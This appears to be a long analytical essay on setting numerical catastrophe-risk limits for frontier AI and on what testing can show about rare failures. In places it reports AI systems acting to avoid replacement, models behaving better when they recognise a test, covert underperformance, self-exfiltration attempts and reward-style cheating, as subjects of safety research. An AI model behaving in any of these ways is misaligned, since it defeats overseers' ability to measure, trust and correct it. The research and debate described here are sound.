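One objection to the first premise is that AI shouldn't be compared with a reactor, because a frontier model is general-purpose software, like an operating system or a spreadsheet. Operating systems and spreadsheets are used in hospitals and power stations, where an error could kill people, but nobody asks their makers to calculate the probability of mass death. Regulators instead assess the finished product, such as a medical device or a flight computer, and hold its manufacturer responsible. On this view, a model should meet a reactor's safety target if it controls a reactor, but needs no target for drafting letters.

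The record of the two industries partly supports this objection. Aviation regulators set no failure rate for software, and the best-known figures for aircraft and reactors are not law. Russell's list also includes medicines, which regulators approve by weighing benefits against side effects in clinical trials, without setting a maximum probability of catastrophe. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general statement about society. Society usually wants evidence before it accepts a dangerous technology, but that evidence often isn't a probability.

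The critic in *Red Lines* would bar language models from any application on which lives depend. The models could then pass as harmless. Such a ban would address accidents with models installed to run dangerous equipment, but not a model that helps someone make a weapon or an agent that breaks into a power grid from an ordinary office computer. Unlike a spreadsheet, which does nothing until somebody uses its results, an agent can plan and act by itself.

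To tell which AI systems the software comparison fits, Song and colleagues separate autonomy, generality and intelligence within a given field. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. Even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive. Systems that combine all three properties are the hardest to control.

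The reply therefore works for highly capable general-purpose agents, the only systems for which Russell and Tegmark need it. But someone could agree that these agents are as dangerous as reactors and still conclude that regulators should treat them like flight software, by prescribing how companies develop and check them. The analogy supports demanding strong evidence in advance. Russell and Tegmark need a further reason to insist that the evidence be a number, and they have offered only the severity of the possible harm.

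### Must anyone show how extinction would happen?

Critics of the second premise object that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the chance that the river reaches a certain height, the exposure is the value of the houses in its way, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the water would destroy. In claims about extinction, the exposure is clearly every human life, but the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague for a matter of such importance. He also thinks more mundane losses are much more likely.

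Russell does describe some mechanisms. An AI could pursue a badly chosen objective too well, for example by getting rid of the people who cause climate change in order to prevent it. He also argues that language models, because they learn by imitating people, are likely to pick up human goals such as staying alive and pursue them as their own. As some evidence of such behaviour, Song and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems took steps to avoid replacement. These accounts make the danger easier to understand, but they are much less detailed than the event trees nuclear engineers use.

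In the Musk case, OpenAI asked the court to keep Russell's evidence from the jury. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement with Russell that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified as an expert and let him testify that AI poses "substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction" unless people learn more about how to control it. But it excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. The court held that an expert may not simply repeat what others have said, and that unsupported figures could unfairly prejudice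 a jury.

The court ruled on whether a jury should hear borrowed numbers, and did not find that catastrophe was impossible or even unlikely. Russell's testimony in December is fairly close to the court's view of those numbers. But courts and reactor regulators place the burden of proof differently. In court, the side that calls an expert must show that the opinion is reliable. A company applying for a reactor licence must show that the reactor is safe, and a regulator who doubts this need not prove that it will melt down. Under the third premise, AI developers would be in the same position as the reactor company.

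Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any figure for the risk is a wild guess. But he considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Even if he is right, the risk could still be far above one in 100 million per year. Some heads of AI companies give much higher figures. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* attributes an estimate of 10 percent to Google's Sundar Pichai and 20 percent to Musk. These are guesses too, but they come from people with a commercial interest in reassuring the public.

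The mathematician Timothy Gowers treats uncertainty as a reason for concern. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, since about eight billion people are alive. This is a good reason to fund research but a less persuasive reason to halt a technology, because the same calculation would make almost any imagined route to extinction look urgent. The argument needs an independent reason to think that the probability is not negligible.

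Song and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma". Early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible. They report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is within the next several years. Some find it implausible, some find it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

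The second premise holds only that AI could do as much harm as a reactor accident or an air crash, not that it could cause extinction. An AI-assisted biological attack or the failure of a national power grid could do that much harm. Benthall's objection therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it creates two problems for the rest of the argument. A permitted probability as low as Russell's makes sense only if extinction is a real possibility. And to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, a developer would need a precise description of it.

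## How small the permitted probability should be

Regulators have mainly chosen acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people already live with, copying the limits of other industries, or weighing costs against benefits, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Russell uses versions of the first two methods to reach his figure of about one in 100 million per year. Researchers who weigh costs against benefits get much higher figures, a few of them above 90 percent.

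### From reactors and asteroids to one in 100 million

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell reasons that if people accept a one-in-10-million chance of a reactor meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The limit should be stricter for extinction because it is worse than a meltdown, but it is less clear why it should be only 10 to 100 times stricter. If the permitted probability were inversely proportional to the number of deaths, starting from the British objective of one in 10 million for 100 deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about one in 800 trillion.

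Some regulators are even stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which the permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. It allows a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000. If the rule were extended to an accident that killed everyone alive, the limit would be about one in 64 billion trillion. The rule was not designed for extinction, and a limit that small would be useless in practice.

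The starting point is also a choice. In Koch's account in The New World, the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in a million, yet the figure for extinction is still one in 100 million. If Russell had started from the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 for core damage, the same tightening would have given a limit for extinction between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Other industries offer little guidance because their limits differ so much. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

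Russell also derives a limit from natural disasters. In testimony that PC Gamer reproduces, he said the risk from AI should be no worse than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on". One in 100 million per year is a plausible figure for asteroids, since one last caused a mass extinction about 66 million years ago. But a single impact is weak evidence of how often they happen, and a similar impact today might not kill every human.

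An AI that just met this benchmark would add as much risk as asteroids already pose. When the NRC compared reactors with existing dangers, it let a plant add only 0.1 percent to the risk. Applied to asteroids, that rule would give a limit of one in 100 billion per year. Applied to an average American's risk of dying in an accident, it would give one in 2 million, which is 50 times looser than Russell's figure. The limit therefore depends on whether extinction should be compared with other ways humanity could end, as Russell assumes in his asteroid argument, or with other ways a person could die.

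### Is AI a million times too dangerous?

Russell compared his target of one in 100 million per year with company leaders' estimates of 10 to 25 percent, and concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Dividing even 10 percent by one in 100 million gives a larger ratio, 10 million. But the leaders' estimates are totals and Russell's target is a yearly rate, so the table shows the totals spread over three periods, with the ratio to one in 100 million in brackets.

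| Total risk | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.0 percent a year (1 million times) | 0.53 percent (530,000 times) | 0.11 percent (105,000 times) |
| 25 percent | 2.8 percent a year (2.8 million times) | 1.4 percent (1.4 million times) | 0.29 percent (290,000 times) |

Russell's range is therefore about right for the looser end of his target and a period of several decades. For a target of one in a billion, every ratio would be ten times larger.

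The comparison has other weaknesses. The 25 percent that Amodei gave Axios was not specifically for extinction. The estimates are also for AI that companies have not built yet, so we can infer little from them about "our AI systems" today. Spreading out the total is also misleading if the danger comes from a single event.

Even if the 25 percent estimate were 1,000 times too high, the yearly risk over 20 years would still be more than 1,000 times Russell's target.

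### One in 100 million in lives and money

Russell's target, a one-in-100-million chance of extinction per year, amounts to 80 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. That figure is an average, since in almost all years nobody would die, but extinction would kill everyone at once. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, according to Koessler and colleagues. A yearly extinction risk of one in a million would just meet that limit, with 8,000 expected deaths a year. If only each person's own chance of dying matters, Russell's target is 100 times stricter than common practice.

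*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. By that measure, avoiding a one-in-100-million risk is worth ten cents. An AI that just met Russell's target would therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if it brought each person more than ten cents' worth of benefit a year. If the benefits were larger, it could pass with much larger risks.

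Justifying a figure as low as Russell's therefore requires a reason beyond the deaths of people now alive. One possible reason is the loss of people who would otherwise be born. If extinction also prevented 800 billion future lives, the expected loss at Russell's target would rise from 80 lives a year to about 8,000. A second is a special aversion to very large losses, like the one in the Dutch rule. Koessler and colleagues also favour a wider margin of safety where harm is irreversible, as extinction would be.

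### Extinction against economic growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone.

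As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption per person. Society should stop the AI when this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent, society should stop at a ratio of ten.

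How soon society gets there depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, well-being approaches a limit as people get richer, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

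If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the stopping point is a ratio of five. Americans are already past that, so society should never turn the AI on, even with a coefficient of 1. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, but moving from one to the other changes the answer from 40 years to none, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than that.

In a second version, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. Halving death rates would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

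| What a successful AI brings | Coefficient near 1 | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because of the ceiling on well-being. Longer life justifies much more, since people would be risking years of life to gain more of them. Of the company leaders' own estimates of extinction risk, 10 percent is too high for any amount of wealth with these coefficients, and 25 percent is acceptable only if AI also makes people live far longer. Even the strictest limit in the table, 1.9 percent, is about 19,000 times what Russell's target would allow over a century.

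Concern for future generations moves the two limits further apart. When Jones gives the future more weight, the limit for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with a coefficient of 2. But if AI also halves death rates, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer as well and, with an unchanged birth rate, more people would be alive at any time.

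That result depends on society having to take the AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower, an option his model leaves out. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and in 2025 corrected a programming error that had hidden some cases in which a pause is the best choice. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

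Jones also thinks we should not ignore a risk just because it is tolerable. In the 2025 paper, he points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to deal with a 0.3 percent risk of death from Covid-19. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

### Extinction against longer lives

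Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned about AI for decades, gives the highest figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He likens AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to bring cures for disease and ageing. He counts only the interests of people now alive.

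In Bostrom's first calculation, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97.1 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

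He then considers the option of waiting. Each year of safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction, but about one person in 40 dies during that year. Society should launch when the benefit of another year's research would no longer make up for the deaths. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, society should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. If research halves the risk every year, it should launch at about 3 percent.

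More elaborate versions lead to similar conclusions. One gives less weight to distant years and to very long lives, and assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 0.6 percent as the lowest risk at launch for this version, and that requires research to remove 99 percent of the risk each year. Another version adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The average risk at launch is still between 4 and 21 percent across eight scenarios. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it fully.

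No version comes near Russell's figure, because too many people would die during the wait. The best length for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence is the only way to save them. In one scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medical advances had already lowered death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 for people who discount the future less.

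The mathematician Olle Häggström regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. His calculation answers a real question about what would lengthen the lives of people alive today, but most people also care about other things. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to go on after them. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, the first calculation would favour a launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years. His later versions, which value very long lives less, reduce this problem but do not remove it. The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's consent to the operation. Russell complains that people who want to hurry AI would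 risk making "the human race go extinct without asking us".

Counting future people makes the permitted probability much smaller if waiting is an option. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 100 million years, with a steady population. Delaying AI by a year would then lose at most one part in 100 million of its benefits, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than that. Waiting would make sense until the total risk had fallen to about one in 100 million. This is a better argument for Russell's number than either of his own, but it limits the total risk rather than the yearly risk, and it works only for people who value distant generations as much as their own.

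### Dividing the total

Russell's figure covers all AI, so a regulator would have to divide it among models. If ten developers each had four models in use, an equal share would be one in 4 billion per model per year. Adding the shares is a cautious method, because the chance that at least one model causes extinction cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, even when they share a flaw. But it leaves out disasters caused by different companies' models interacting. Equal shares would also reward a company for splitting one model into two, and every new competitor would tighten the limit for the rest.

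A regulator can also divide the total by type of danger. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gases and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000, slightly more than the sum of the three. An AI developer might prefer a combined limit because the developer could then accept more risk of misuse in return for less risk of losing control.

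Choosing the period that the limit covers is harder. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit business planning, but someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, so the harm would fall outside the period. A yearly limit also suits one-time dangers poorly. A developer about to launch the first superintelligence could ask to use a century's allowance at once, which would raise the limit from one in 100 million to one in a million. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether to permit that.

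It also matters which harms count toward a company's share. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the harm that AI adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But a company could argue that its model adds almost no harm because a competitor is about to release a similar one. If every company may argue this way, each can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

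### Who may set the figure

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Russell also wants governments to set it. But extinction would affect every country, and no national regulator is accountable to the people in other countries who would bear the risk it permits.

People within one country would also want different limits. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Jones finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for growth. Healthy people in rich countries, who include most AI researchers and regulators, have more reason to wait. A government could consult the public, as the NRC did on its safety goals, but people's interests would still differ.

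Setting the figure before anyone estimates the risk prevents a company from looking at its result and then declaring it acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise against deciding whether a model may go ahead by a numerical limit alone. For now, they would use the limit as one consideration among several, mainly to help choose which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards.

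## What testing can show about rare failures

Testers can put bounds on failure rates of one in 1,000 or even one in a million, so Russell and Tegmark's fourth premise, that training and testing models cannot produce the figure they want, is too sweeping for ordinary failures. The premise is right about catastrophes, because the permitted rates are far lower and the assumptions needed to derive a bound from test results are much harder to defend.

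### The rule of three

The bound of three in 1,000 for a component that has passed 1,000 trials in a row is one case of a general rule. If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which drops to 5 percent when *np* reaches 3. After *n* straight passes, a tester can therefore rule out any failure rate above 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

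The table applies the rule to the FAA's targets for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions.

| Permitted rate | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
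| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A language model can be tested much faster than an aircraft, but it also has many more chances to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people send language models billions of queries a day. If a model answers a million test prompts without a serious failure, the tester can then say that it fails on no more than three prompts in a million. At a billion prompts a day, that still allows 3,000 daily failures.

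To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need to run three billion prompts without seeing a failure. A large developer could run that many, but a person or a program would have to judge the answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000, it would raise 300,000 false alarms. If it missed half of the real failures, the true limit would be twice as high as the tester thought.

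Measuring a rate precisely takes more trials than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts. A tester using ordinary sampling would need about 10 million prompts to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value.

### Why software engineers gave up on one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot measure failure rates below about one in 10 million hours. They argued that two possible workarounds would also require an impractical amount of testing. The first is to track how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults and project the trend, but the last few faults take too long to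 appear. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but experiments had shown that programmers working separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the whole system.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines what a tester should believe after a long run without failure. A tester who started with no strong opinion should give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be confident that it will run for another billion hours after such a short test, the tester must have been almost convinced before the test began. The paper also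 considers other grounds for confidence, including good development practice and the record of similar products, but finds none strong enough to make up for the limited test evidence.

Later researchers worked out a cautious way to combine such grounds with test results. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor first states how likely every possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities as results come in. Few assessors can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. Many complete sets of probabilities may fit those beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that gives the worst answer. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo applied this approach in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013) to the case where an assessor thinks a program may have no faults.

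The prior belief can greatly reduce the testing needed. If an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program is free of faults, then after *n* hours without failure the worst-case chance of failure in the next hour is about 0.04/*n*. Lowering that chance to one in a billion would take about 39 million hours without failure. An assessor who is 99 percent sure would need 3.7 million hours, which 1,000 machines could complete in five months.

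But the assessor needs a good reason for the 99 percent confidence. An assessor might have one for a short program that several teams have checked line by line, but not for a frontier model, because people who look for faults in it keep finding them, as the competition with more than 60,000 successful attacks showed. The assessor could make a narrower claim, such as that a model has no tendency at all to resist being switched off, but nobody yet knows how to justify 99 percent confidence in that either.

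### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, but many AI tests deliberately are not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that measures reliability. Red teams look for faults, so they choose prompts likely to make the model fail. This finds faults efficiently, but the number found and fixed is weak evidence of how often users will encounter the rest.

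Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. Fixing many faults may therefore make a system only slightly safer.

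Goldman and Tsotsos think it is impossible to get a random sample of real use for many applications of image recognition. Nobody can list every picture a system might be given, so the builders of test sets choose categories and fill them with whatever images they can easily find. Classifiers have scored much lower on new test sets, even when researchers built them the same way as the originals. Goldman and Tsotsos make an exception for cases where some process already records everything, such as when a hospital keeps all its X-rays for a year.

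A chatbot developer can keep records of what users ask, much like the hospital's archive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's records, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After release, the researchers compared their forecasts with the new model's behaviour in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

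Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, which is impressive for a test carried out before release. For GPT-5.4, one of the newer models, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better where the rate had changed substantially. The worst forecast, for a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

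The method also works only for fairly common behaviour. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent of replies. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would happen almost 30,000 times a day.

Records of past use also go out of date. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how to allow for this, using the example of a system that recognises stop signs on German roads. They want 99.99 percent confidence that it misses no more than two signs in 1,000. In a test on 100,000 images, it would have to miss fewer than 149. But some cars will cross into France, and the signs' design may change. If one use in 2,000 falls outside the test conditions, the cautious assumption is that the system fails in all those cases.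 That uses up a quarter of the permitted failures, so the test must now show that the system misses no more than about 1.5 signs in 1,000.

The same allowance would make a very small target extremely hard to meet. To meet a limit of one failure in a billion uses, a developer would have to show that fewer than one use in a billion falls outside the tested conditions, and for an open-ended system, nobody can say exactly where those conditions end.

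Attackers make the problem worse because they look for failures and repeat them. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When the researchers asked for 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. The first result therefore greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can ask repeatedly.

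### Models that behave differently when tested

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the test results do not apply to real use. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of a million tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 10,000 give the tester evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate should be three in 10,000 rather than three in a million. The tester does not know which 10,000 they are, or even that the model recognised the rest.

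Tests that start from real conversations reduce this risk. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in their simulations as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional tests. This is reassuring for everyday misbehaviour but less so for loss of control, because ordinary conversations rarely offer a model a chance to escape oversight, and if a tester invents one, the model may realise it is being tested.

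The opposite problem is covert underperformance, in which a model performs below its ability without revealing it. A test of dangerous abilities would then understate what the model can do, and developers who use AI to run safety tests could get poor work without knowing it.

### Identical copies and events that happen once

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy is likely to defeat them all. The 3/*n* rule can still put an upper bound on the average number of failures, but it does not show whether they will be spread over a year or happen on the same afternoon. A power grid may survive 1,000 separate faults but collapse if they coincide. Lohn points out that human operators differ, which gives some protection against a whole fleet failing together. But nobody could test every pilot as thoroughly as a developer can test one model. Identical copies also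 make poor backups for each other, just as a second hydraulic system is of little use if one burst tyre can disable both.

Some catastrophes, such as extinction, can happen only once. By the rule of three, a tester would need 300 million years without extinction to show that the yearly risk is below Russell's one in 100 million. Running a thousand machines at once would not shorten the test, because there is only one world to observe. The record is also biased, because people can read it only if extinction has not happened, however high the risk was.

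Testers can instead observe less dangerous events, such as a model trying to copy itself out of a sealed computer. They can estimate an upper limit on how often this happens in tests, but they need a risk model to estimate the chance of catastrophe from that. They also can't simply add up the clean records of successive models, since an earlier model may have behaved well because it lacked the ability to misbehave.

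### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test with no failures can still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, used near misses to forecast failures in much larger samples. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The researchers measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, then looked at how this chance rose among the riskiest questions as the sample of questions grew.

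An invented example shows how the forecast works. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers found that it falls by about the same proportion each time the sample becomes ten times larger, so the next exponents are about 2.7 and 1.8. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60. The method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

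The researchers tried the approach on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI wrote 100,000 questions about each, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. The approach also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when carrying out a task.

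This is a good answer to the claim that a clean test provides no information about rarer failures. But the result is an estimate rather than a bound, and Jones and colleagues never forecast for a sample more than 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 questions to a billion would require the pattern to hold over a millionfold increase. They expect that it could, because the extra increase is modest on a logarithmic scale.

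They also assume that the test and real use contain the same kinds of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. It proposes fine-tuning models so that their worst failures follow the pattern more closely. That would make the forecasts more accurate, but it could not add the missing inputs to the test. For loss of control, the missing input might be a model's first real opportunity to escape.

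### Estimating rare failures from inside the model

Another approach, importance sampling, is to make failures more common in the test and then correct for it. If a tester uses a risky kind of prompt 1,000 times as often as real users do, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the tester can still estimate how often failures happen in real use.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as computer code or Spanish words, to three very small language models with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would choose a particular word fragment next. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each estimation method could use only 65,536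 runs, so plain sampling would rarely produce the event.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The next best came from a method that did not need to find any failures. It records the models' internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each recording into two parts, and recombines the parts in every possible way. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output. It assumes the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

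The less accurate method, which studies a model's internals, may be more useful for loss of control. Wu and Hilton are concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but would act differently if it detected evidence that it was in real use. Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour, which might be practically impossible. They compare this to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate from how the function works. Studying a model's internals might likewise make it possible to estimate the chance of bad behaviour without triggering it.

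This is still a research aim. The events in the experiment were single word fragments, whereas a catastrophe would involve long sequences of actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the scoring also adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The paper reports that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, while recombining internal activity tended to give estimates that were too high. For a safety target, it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it, and an estimate of zero is the worst error. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased in two of the three models, but these models again had only one to four layers.

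Researchers have applied related methods to larger models to estimate less extreme probabilities. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, sampled harmful answers from the altered model, and corrected the result for the alteration. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But each estimate applied to one request, and harmless rewording of that request could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

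Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how likely a rare behaviour was in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' internals. They worked in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the worst results and searching nearby for worse ones. If every stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. For these two frontier models, they tested only for excessively long answers. The prompts came from random points in another model's map of word fragments, not from users, and they warn that the probabilities are not rates for real use.

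### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl propose basing a legal certificate on testing. A regulator would first publish the permitted failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer would then test the system and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. Other people could repeat the test without seeing inside the model, which is an advantage over relying on a company's description of its own safety procedures.

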